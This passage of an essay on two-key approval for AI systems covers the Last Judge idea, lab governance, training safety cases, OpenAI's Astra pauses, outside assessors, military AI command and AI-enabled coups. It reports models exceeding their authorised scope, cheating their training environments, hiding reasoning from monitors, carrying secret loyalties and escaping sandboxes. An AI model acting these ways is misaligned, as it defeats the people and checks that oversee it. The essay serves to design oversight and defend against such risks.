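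The programmers would be approving a method without knowing what objective it would produce, so Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, examine the predicted outcome first. The judge would answer yes or no, and the AI could go ahead only after a yes.

Yudkowsky would let the judge refuse the outcome but not ask for changes, because programmers who could edit it would in effect be taking over the world. Refusing it would leave humanity no worse off than before. But repeated refusals would also let the programmers steer, since they could keep trying new designs until they got a future they liked, so Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. He measures their influence in bits. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

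A judge could easily refuse something good. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most of those who wanted to abolish slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects that something about a much better future would horrify people today too, so horror alone would not be enough reason for the judge to refuse. He also thinks that if he wrote down ten of the dilemmas a judge might face, he would get some of them wrong.

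Yudkowsky never committed to having a Last Judge. He thought further theory would show whether the AI needed one, and he warned that the role would be difficult to set up safely. One difficulty is that the judge would see a forecast made by the AI, so a fault in the AI could also mislead the judge.

Under a two-key rule, the Last Judge would count as a second alignment key. The AI's calculation is in effect a prediction that humanity would endorse the outcome, and the judge checks that prediction. Neither the calculation nor the judge's check shows that people could stop the AI later. Yudkowsky expected that the programmers would at some point have to start the AI irrevocably.

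A later forum post, *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI*, argues against using the idea to postpone the question of what objective an AI should have. Nobody knows how long that question will take to answer or how much time there is. The post is right that a veto doesn't supply a good objective. If every design leads to a bad outcome, a perfect judge will refuse them all, but an imperfect judge may eventually approve one.

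### Anthropic: the board and the Trust

AI companies make a less final version of this decision each time they train or release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages the most serious risks. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the policy has relied on Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports also give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment.

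Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger its model adds to what already exists. A second approval is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument that "others are doing it anyway" persuasive. GovAI describes this requirement as an additional commitment for special cases.

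According to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust's design keeps trustees from having a financial interest in Anthropic, which makes them independent of the company in one important way. But the same announcement said that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Trustees will probably choose directors who think as they do, so the Trust and the board may well make the same mistakes. They also read the same report, and both decide whether the risk is acceptable. The rule is therefore closer to a bank's four-eyes principle than to separate keys for alignment and control.

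The Trust gained further powers in April, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. These powers make the trustees less dependent on management for information, which should make their approval a stronger check when the policy requires it. They do not let the Trust stop a model when its approval is not required.

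An independent third party must also review a report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI notes that the first condition is a very high bar. The second depends on how Anthropic judges its own redactions, so the company has some control over whether the review happens.

Whoever decides that a threshold has not been reached can avoid the checks that come with it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this threshold out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage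 for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold. A two-key rule could likewise treat doubt about whether an approval is necessary as a reason to get one.

Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it to. That freedom is useful, but someone still has to decide to pause.

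### OpenAI: advisers, managers and a board committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Under the original 2023 rules, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a preparedness team tested the models and wrote reports, and the board could reverse management's decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes an advisory group that reports to both management and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

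Under this arrangement, a model that OpenAI's management has approved goes ahead unless the board intervenes. Under a two-key rule, it could not go ahead until the board had also approved it. The advisory group can make a decision embarrassing by recommending against it, but cannot block it.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Any approval should include such a record, so that people know in advance what should make them reconsider. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", which leaves OpenAI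 a lot of discretion.

OpenAI described the process again in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. OpenAI may discuss the conclusions with the advisory group, which still only advises, and the board committee oversees the process. Reviewing the model at each stage addresses the problem of approvals that come too late.

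The advisers also work for the managers whose plans they assess. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, a team that management can reorganise is not in a strong position to refuse management.

Google DeepMind's rules require the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve a response plan when one of its models reaches an alert threshold. The passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists three councils as examples and joins them with "and/or", so approval from one may be enough. All three belong to Google or Google DeepMind.

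Of the three companies, only Anthropic clearly requires approval from two bodies, and only in special cases. In these accounts of their rules, none of the companies asks one approver to sign off on a model's aims and another on its limits.

### Safety cases for training

The closest match to paired approval is OpenAI's proposal *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

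Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI companies, which would have to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development here means designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards to it.

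A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Ordinary testing stops a model only if somebody finds a danger, so a model can proceed when nobody has run the relevant test. If the developer needs a safety case to proceed, a missing test leaves a gap in the argument, and an approver can refuse for that reason alone.

OpenAI's guidelines have three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

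- **Alignment training.** Developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training data, and adjust the scoring so that a model loses points for exploiting its test environment. They track evaluation awareness and set levels at which it blocks further progress. The programs that score the model do not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model that received rewards for how its reasoning looked might learn to hide things from monitors.
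- **Containment.** Developers attack their own sandboxes and research systems, using saved versions of the model that they are training, to find gaps before the model does. They also test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of internet pages.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, with an emphasis on missing as few as possible. It can alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards, so that an agent cannot cover its tracks.

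An alignment keyholder could approve the training, and a control keyholder could approve the containment. Monitoring would matter to both, because a detected attempt to cheat gives the alignment keyholder evidence about the model's aims, and an automatic pause on detection gives the control keyholder a way to stop the attempt.

Dividing the evidence is not enough if one person then weighs it all together. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 0.5% chance that a training run will produce a misaligned model that escapes. If staff believe the training has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned model, they could accept a sandbox from which such a model would escape 20% of the time, because 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%. But if the real chance of misalignment is 10%, the risk is 2%, four times the limit. A separate control keyholder who insisted on an escape rate of 5%, however good the training looked, would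 have kept the risk at 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

A two-key version of OpenAI's proposal would need two signatures, and the argument for containment would have to assume that the alignment training had failed. It would also need to cover a model's release and its use inside the company, because the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This is a reason for caution about how much assurance an approved safety case would give. Nobody can yet list the ways a new model might misbehave, as an engineer often can for a valve, so an approver will have to judge how much the safety case leaves out.

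### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI twice held back work on its Astra models in 2026, first mainly over security and then after tests of the model's behaviour. It did not call either decision two-key, but together they show both kinds of refusal.

The first came in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then opened a more restricted route for running code and assessed each piece of work before allowing it to resume. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads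 stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to better-protected environments.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The requirements included isolating untrusted code, restricting network access and removing standing privileges. They would have applied even to a perfectly well-behaved model, so stopping work over them was the kind of refusal a control keyholder would make.

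OpenAI treated its largest planned reinforcement learning run differently, keeping it on hold while the company checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The run had to meet both kinds of requirement before it could restart, so this was the closest thing to a two-key decision in the episode. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

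OpenAI's new monitoring included a rule with an effect similar to that of a missing approval. If a serious alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules for such decisions, while it was making them.

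The second decision concerned a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also refers to holding the model back.

This second refusal is mainly about alignment, although "scope" might suggest the control key, because the tests measured whether the model chose to stay within its limits. A control keyholder would ask whether permissions and barriers could keep it there whatever it chose. OpenAI might have answered yes for some customers, such as those running the model without internet access, and still had good reason not to release a model that kept trying to exceed its instructions.

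Both cases are evidence that a company will sometimes refuse itself approval, even when refusing brings what OpenAI described as significant costs and delays. But the first refusal followed a public disaster, which makes caution easier to defend inside a company. The decisions also don't show how often OpenAI approved something it should have stopped, and in each case the organisation that wanted the model also judged the evidence. A second approver would make a difference when management found the evidence good enough and the approver did not.

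### Outside assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

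| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
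| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Most of these assessors' work concerns alignment, but their studies of safeguards and monitoring would also help a control keyholder. As thezvi points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments.

Their power comes from what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

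This is better than the terms of a summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

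Assessors still have much narrower access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the assessors seem to be able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

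The objection matters because an assessor who sees only what the company selects is like a keyholder who must rely on the agent's description of its own command. Even a scrupulous company will tend to leave out problems it has not noticed, and an assessor may discover those by talking freely to employees.

The assessors also have no vote. A four-month study may end after OpenAI has finished the training run or released the model. For an assessment to serve as an approval, OpenAI would have to agree in advance not to proceed until the assessor had signed. The wait would put pressure on the assessor to finish quickly. A limited version seems feasible, such as giving METR the right to delay the next stage of a training run for a week while it investigates a serious finding.

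An assessor with that power would need stronger protection from conflicts of interest. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the hope of being bought could influence another assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosure, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

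### The White House accord

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

An auditor and a board committee have different powers, so they are not equivalent keyholders. The auditor is an outside adviser who normally examines whether a company's controls exist and work, then reports the findings. The committee is part of the company and may be able to block a model by ordering management to stop, depending on the authority the board gives it. The accord is voluntary, and no law obliges a company to act on its auditor's report.

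The arrangement could still do some good, because a committee that ignored a critical report would struggle to claim later that nobody had warned it. This may matter more since California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can impose obligations that a company cannot waive, but lawsuits usually come after the harm.

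### A board with power to block

Hastings-Woodhouse would give an oversight body legal power before anything goes wrong. In her report, she imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, but she takes no position on whether it should. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject the main decisions, particularly training new models and expanding a system's permissions.

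The project would have to make an affirmative safety case at each formal checkpoint before it could continue. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, so the board would not be the only group able to halt the project.

A board can block only what it hears about, so much of the report covers how to keep it informed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing in 2025, the factor that triggered new tests was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these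 rules would trigger six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

For emergencies, she suggests copying a US system called CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought their managers were ignoring a danger could use a protected channel for dissent, with a representative to speak for them anonymously.

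This board would have more power than any outside assessor at OpenAI, and its approval would be mandatory rather than advisory. But it would still be a single approver, judging a model's aims and containment together. Congress could separate the two judgements by dividing the board into an alignment panel and a control panel, each with its own staff, and requiring both panels to approve each training run and expansion of permissions.

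## Preventing one person from holding both keys

Dividing a board into an alignment panel and a control panel achieves little if the president can appoint and dismiss the members of both. Even if the panels have separate staff and signatures, a president who wants a training run to go ahead can fill both with people who will approve it, and so in effect holds both keys.

A leader can gain control of both keys without forging anything. He can appoint loyal people, threaten the careers of those already in place, or dismiss anyone who refuses and try again with their replacement. He may also be able to change the rule, for example by ordering a programmer to make the enforcement point accept one signature instead of two.

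If 80% of qualified candidates would refuse an improper request, a leader who can dismiss keyholders freely will need an average of five appointments to find one who approves. In October 1973, President Nixon had to turn to three officials to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public refusals damaged Nixon politically but did not save the prosecutor's job.

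### Torges's argument about military command

The stakes are highest when the AI systems are weapons. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, begins with how armed forces turn general orders into specific ones. An order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders, such as an order to steer a ship to certain coordinates. A commander controls the force only because people at each level pass the orders down and carry them out.

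Those people also have a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. They rarely do, but because they can, a corrupt order from the top does not automatically reach every unit.

Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. Under the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. At the next stage, a person gives a lead drone a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and the lead drone divides it among the others, so the person no longer directs each one. In principle, this process could continue until one person commands a fully automated force.

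The danger grows well before then, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each of whom can stop it and has an independent 20% chance of doing so. It gets through 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. With three officers it gets through 51% of the time, and with none it always does. Real officers influence each other, so a long chain protects less well than these invented figures suggest, but removing officers still makes refusal less likely.

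Torges describes three kinds of attacker who could exploit such a force. Foreign hackers could take over a system that commands many others. The few people left in the chain of command could use the force to stage a coup. The AI systems could also make a catastrophic mistake, or be misaligned and use their position against the government. He doubts that armed forces will avoid the problem by declining to automate, because autonomous systems don't tire and a country whose rival has adopted them may feel compelled to follow.

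### Why commanders resist one of the safeguards

Nuclear weapons also give a few people overwhelming force, and Torges sorts nuclear states' safeguards into three types.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Methods | Effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Cryptographic authentication, secure communications | Protects the commander's control |
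| Containment | An attacker who captures one part of the network cannot turn the whole force | Limits on how much of the force each part can reach, no vulnerability common to all of it | Protects the commander's control |
| Soundness of command | Somebody checks the orders given at the top | Approval by more than one party, or refusal by subordinates on narrow grounds such as illegality | Constrains the commander |

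Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which stop other people from stealing their forces. Soundness of command usually needs their consent, but Torges expects them to resist it because it limits what they can do themselves.

This account of the incentives is convincing, although containment may be less welcome than it implies. Suppose a coup requires 30% of a force and no part of the network can command more than 5%. A hacker would have to capture six parts, unless they all ran software with the same flaw. A president would happily apply the 5% limit to every officer but would be much less willing to apply it to himself, and if he were exempt, he could still order the whole force to stage a coup.

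The control keyholder handles containment. Soundness of command includes the part of the alignment keyholder's job that concerns the principal, because an obedient system does more harm if the person instructing it is the problem. Integrity of command supports both keys but cannot replace either, because a genuine order can still be terrible.

Even an ambitious leader has one selfish reason to keep a control key. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to seize power would make it easy for misaligned systems to take that power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. This might deter a cautious leader, but not one confident that the AI is loyal.

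### What nuclear history shows about the three safeguards

The main technical safeguard for integrity of command is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Before the United States had these locks, the general in charge of each weapon effectively controlled it. General Horace Wade later said he had worried that his superior at Strategic Air Command, General Power, could launch the force under certain conditions.

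In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The armed forces had long resisted them, partly because they feared a lock might fail in a crisis and partly because they would lose some independence. Fitting locks to weapons elsewhere took much longer, and the navy finished only in 1996 or 1997.

The locks can work well. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. But people who dislike a lock can make it useless. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, Strategic Air Command worried that its crews would not have the codes when they needed them, so it set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. He said the launch checklists included this combination until 1977. The air force told a congressional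 committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. That statement does not clearly settle whether the code was set to zeros.

This history fits Torges's argument if we trace the incentives to particular people. The locks gave the president more control and the generals less, and the generals resisted them. Officers who lose some discretion to an AI command system may likewise find ways around its safeguards, even those the head of state wants.

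Presidents also gave some of their control away. In 1957, President Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they could not reach him, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that communications between Washington and the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, failed for part of every day. Felt passed the authority on to officers below him, whose own links to Hawaii often failed. Routine communications failures therefore made a power meant for a national catastrophe available to several people.

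Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept these arrangements largely unchanged, although in 1968 Johnson revised a plan that had authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack, even a conventional one, left the president dead or unreachable, regardless of which country was responsible. Blair said the Clinton administration quietly reduced the delegated powers in about 1993 but did not collect the codes commanders already had. The public got official confirmation of the arrangements only in 1998.

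The United States has made much less progress on soundness of command. American doctrine defines nuclear command as authority exercised by the president, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Two-person rules apply only to the crews who carry out the order.

The usual justification for letting one person decide alone is speed. If a country wants to launch its missiles before incoming ones destroy them, its leader may have only minutes to decide. In other situations, as the Arms Control Association notes, leaders may have days or weeks. The case for a single decision-maker is much weaker then, because a second person would have time to consider the order.

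The Communist Party's Politburo and its Central Military Commission must both agree before China puts its nuclear weapons on alert or uses them. On paper, this is a stronger check than any in the American system. But Xi Jinping leads both bodies, so the rule protects less against him than against anyone else, even though he is the person who would most need checking.

### Major Hering's question

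In late 1973, while Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training to serve in a Minuteman launch crew. During a class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president.

The air force removed Hering from training. He did not get a satisfactory answer and asked for other duties, but the air force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". When he appealed, the air force told a board of inquiry that an officer carrying out a launch order did not need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being and had sworn an oath. The board ruled against him, and he left the air force in 1975.

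Russell Dougherty, a senior general, claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to launch. Hering denied this, saying that he had always been prepared to follow orders, but had assumed that some check on the president existed and wanted to know about it.

The crew's procedure establishes only that an order is genuine, so the codes would still match if a deranged president gave the order. Adding more crews would provide more protection against a forged order or a rogue officer, but none against that president.

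The air force's position is defensible. If each crew formed its own view of every launch order, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and a crew underground has little information to judge by. But these are reasons to have someone else judge the order, and the air force did not show Hering that anyone else was responsible for doing so.

The case of Stanislav Petrov shows what judgement can add to verification. In 1983, the Soviet officer was monitoring a warning system that reported incoming American missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he knew that the system was new and untested, discounted the alert and did not report it to his superiors. Verification would only have confirmed that the alert came from the real system. Petrov was judging whether the attack was real, which is easier than judging whether a president should respond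 to one. He also had only one alarm to consider and enough time to doubt it. The Center points out that an officer using a modern AI system might have to acknowledge dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

The lesson for a two-key rule is to write down the question each keyholder must answer and to give them enough information to answer it. An alignment keyholder who confirms only that a command really came from the president does the same job as a launch crew.

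### Proposals against AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They consider systems more capable than any today, which could replace soldiers, officials and programmers. Leaders could make such systems openly loyal to themselves, or developers could build in secret loyalties. A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

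In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow illegal orders, which makes a coup possible even if no one planned one in advance.

For military systems, the report suggests two ways to divide control. One is to keep the existing chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general needs other people to use a large force. The other is to let large groups of weapons act together but require several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

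The first arrangement preserves something like the refusals Torges describes in a human army. The second is easier to combine with fast, coordinated action, but it relies heavily on the approvers being independent. For example, requiring approval from three generals who owe their positions to the same president is closer to requiring one approval than three.

The report also recommends training AI systems to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into other models. A more speculative proposal would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers, who can refuse orders, would then have to respond to any rebellion. The weapons would also have an off switch that did not depend on a model's judgement.

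An AI system can reliably refuse illegal orders only if it interprets the law and the facts correctly. It may lack the context to tell whether an order is legal, and the air force thought a launch officer should lack that context too. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A leader could also use another AI system to write a justification that gets the AI-controlled weapons to comply. Forethought therefore wants many independent groups to test the systems in a very wide range of situations before anyone deploys them.

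Similar approvals could protect the development of AI models. The report suggests that models could decline to help with research that might produce secret loyalties or remove safeguards unless several people sign off. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures. Changes to a model's written instructions should also require several approvals, since a leader who can edit them alone could delete the sentence that tells the model to refuse illegal orders.

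Secret loyalties are harder to prevent because a model with harmless written instructions can still have them. They could also give one person both keys without anyone appointing that person as a keyholder. Suppose a government uses one AI model to review whether orders are legitimate and another to review whether they stay within limits. If an executive secretly made an earlier model loyal to himself, and that model helped build both reviewers, he may control both approvals. Buying the reviewers from different companies helps only if the companies did not rely on the same AI system to develop them.

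Some of the report's other measures address this problem. Different teams would handle different stages of development, more than one person would review the code, and outside auditors would examine the training data and the model itself. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places and regularly check the model against it for changes. This check would not detect a secret loyalty that was already in the model when they took the fingerprint.

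According to the report, a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they are still likely to help, partly because some leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity came along. This is plausible, and a reason to adopt the rules early, while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them.

### The worry about accountable leaders

A president or prime minister can lose an election and a general can face a court martial, but an AI system that refuses an order faces neither. If it wrongly refuses to defend a city, the elected leader will be responsible for a decision somebody else made, perhaps a company employee who wrote the model's instructions years earlier.

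War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that a person given a position becomes answerable but an AI agent given one does not, so human commanders must own all the authority and all the risk. The article is about using agents well, not about coups, but its principle is hard to reconcile with weapons that can overrule the commander who answers for them.

Forethought recognises a version of this danger. If AI systems inferred what the people who wrote their instructions had intended, those people would gain far too much power. If the systems deferred completely to a committee that interpreted the instructions, the committee could stage a coup. Courts do not have that kind of power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the government.

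Soldiers disagree with each other, so one who misunderstands the law usually affects only a small part of an operation. If every drone runs the same model, a misreading of the law could make the whole force refuse orders at once, and a clever justification that fools one drone would fool them all. Using models from several developers would reduce these risks but would make the force harder to coordinate.

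These are good reasons to limit vetoes, but not to do without them. Accountability works after the event and needs institutions that can still act. Voters cannot remove a leader who has used an automated army to cancel elections. A right to refuse illegal orders would not be a new restriction on leaders, since soldiers already have that right. Replacing soldiers with machines that always obey would give leaders a power that voters had not agreed to.

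A veto also needs to be narrow, like a court's power to block unlawful orders, because a committee that can block unwise orders takes over part of the elected government's job of deciding policy. The case for a veto is strongest when leaders have time to consult and the force would be used at home, as in sending autonomous weapons into the capital. It is weakest for defence against a missile that will arrive in ten minutes. A government could reasonably require both approvals for the domestic deployment and give commanders advance permission, within strict limits, for the missile defence.

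### Appointment, tenure and records

The keyholders should owe their positions to different people. For a centralised national AI project, Forethought suggests that the legislature could approve who is appointed to the top posts and who is removed. Control over removals is probably more valuable, because a leader who can dismiss keyholders freely can keep replacing them until one agrees. However, the legislature's approval adds little if the leader's party dominates it and does what the leader wants. It would be safer for the government to choose one keyholder and for a court or an opposition-led committee to choose the other.

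Long, staggered terms also slow a takeover. Suppose each panel has nine members who serve for nine years, with one place opening every year. A president could fill four places in a four-year term, one short of a majority. With five members and five-year terms, he would have a majority after three years. Secure tenure makes incompetent keyholders hard to remove, so an independent body should be able to dismiss them for reasons such as taking bribes or repeatedly failing planted tests. Members should also stay until their successors arrive. Otherwise, a leader could paralyse a panel by leaving places empty, then use the paralysis as a reason to abolish it.

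The same principles apply to a company on a smaller scale. If the retailer's head of operations wants its agent to delete old orders, she should not set either keyholder's pay. The alignment keyholder might report to the head of the customer business and the control keyholder to a committee of the board. The chief executive may still be able to replace the alignment keyholder, but would need the board's help to replace the control keyholder.

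Changing the rule should be at least as hard as acting under it. Any change to the enforcement point's software, its list of authorised signers or the model's written instructions should therefore require both approvals. A waiting period of, say, 30 days for any change that loosens the rule would give other people time to object. Changes that tighten it could take effect at once, since delaying them would prolong a known risk.

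Logs make it harder to pressure a keyholder quietly. They should record ordinary approvals and any attempts to remove a keyholder or change the rule, and people whom the leader cannot dismiss should have copies. Forethought proposes sharing sensitive information about AI projects with trusted outsiders, including auditors and legislators from all the major parties. It also warns that reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly against someone who needs many harmful responses from a model. With military systems, one harmful response may be enough. A log could help a legislature punish a minister who pressured a keyholder, but it could not undo an attack on the legislature.

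### Emergency bypasses

Some emergencies leave no time for two approvals, and a keyholder may be dead or unreachable when an emergency begins. Substitute keyholders help only if they have been trained to judge the orders they sign. In 1981, Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, pointed out that most of the people in line to succeed the president knew almost nothing about nuclear command.

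A bypass temporarily gives one person both keys, so its conditions matter as much as the ordinary rule. Admiral Felt's case shows why its designers should measure how often its trigger occurs. If communications fail for an hour a day, a bypass that requires only a failed connection is available for 365 hours a year. Also requiring independent evidence of an attack would make the bypass available much less often. Someone other than the person who gains power from the bypass should certify the emergency.

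The bypass should also permit fewer actions than the two keys together. One person might be allowed to stop an AI system, shoot down incoming missiles or keep a hospital running, but not to start a new training run or send weapons against citizens. The enforcement point can apply these limits automatically, notify the other keyholder and the outside holders of the logs at once, and end the permission after a few hours unless both keyholders renew it.

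Deciding how much to keep secret is harder. An enemy who knows exactly when a single commander can act may try to create or prevent those conditions. But the American public did not officially learn of Eisenhower's instructions for four decades, so it could not object to them. A government could disclose that a bypass exists and what limits it, while keeping the codes and the names of the substitutes secret. Someone also has to cancel the codes after the emergency. By Blair's account, the Clinton administration left such codes in military hands.
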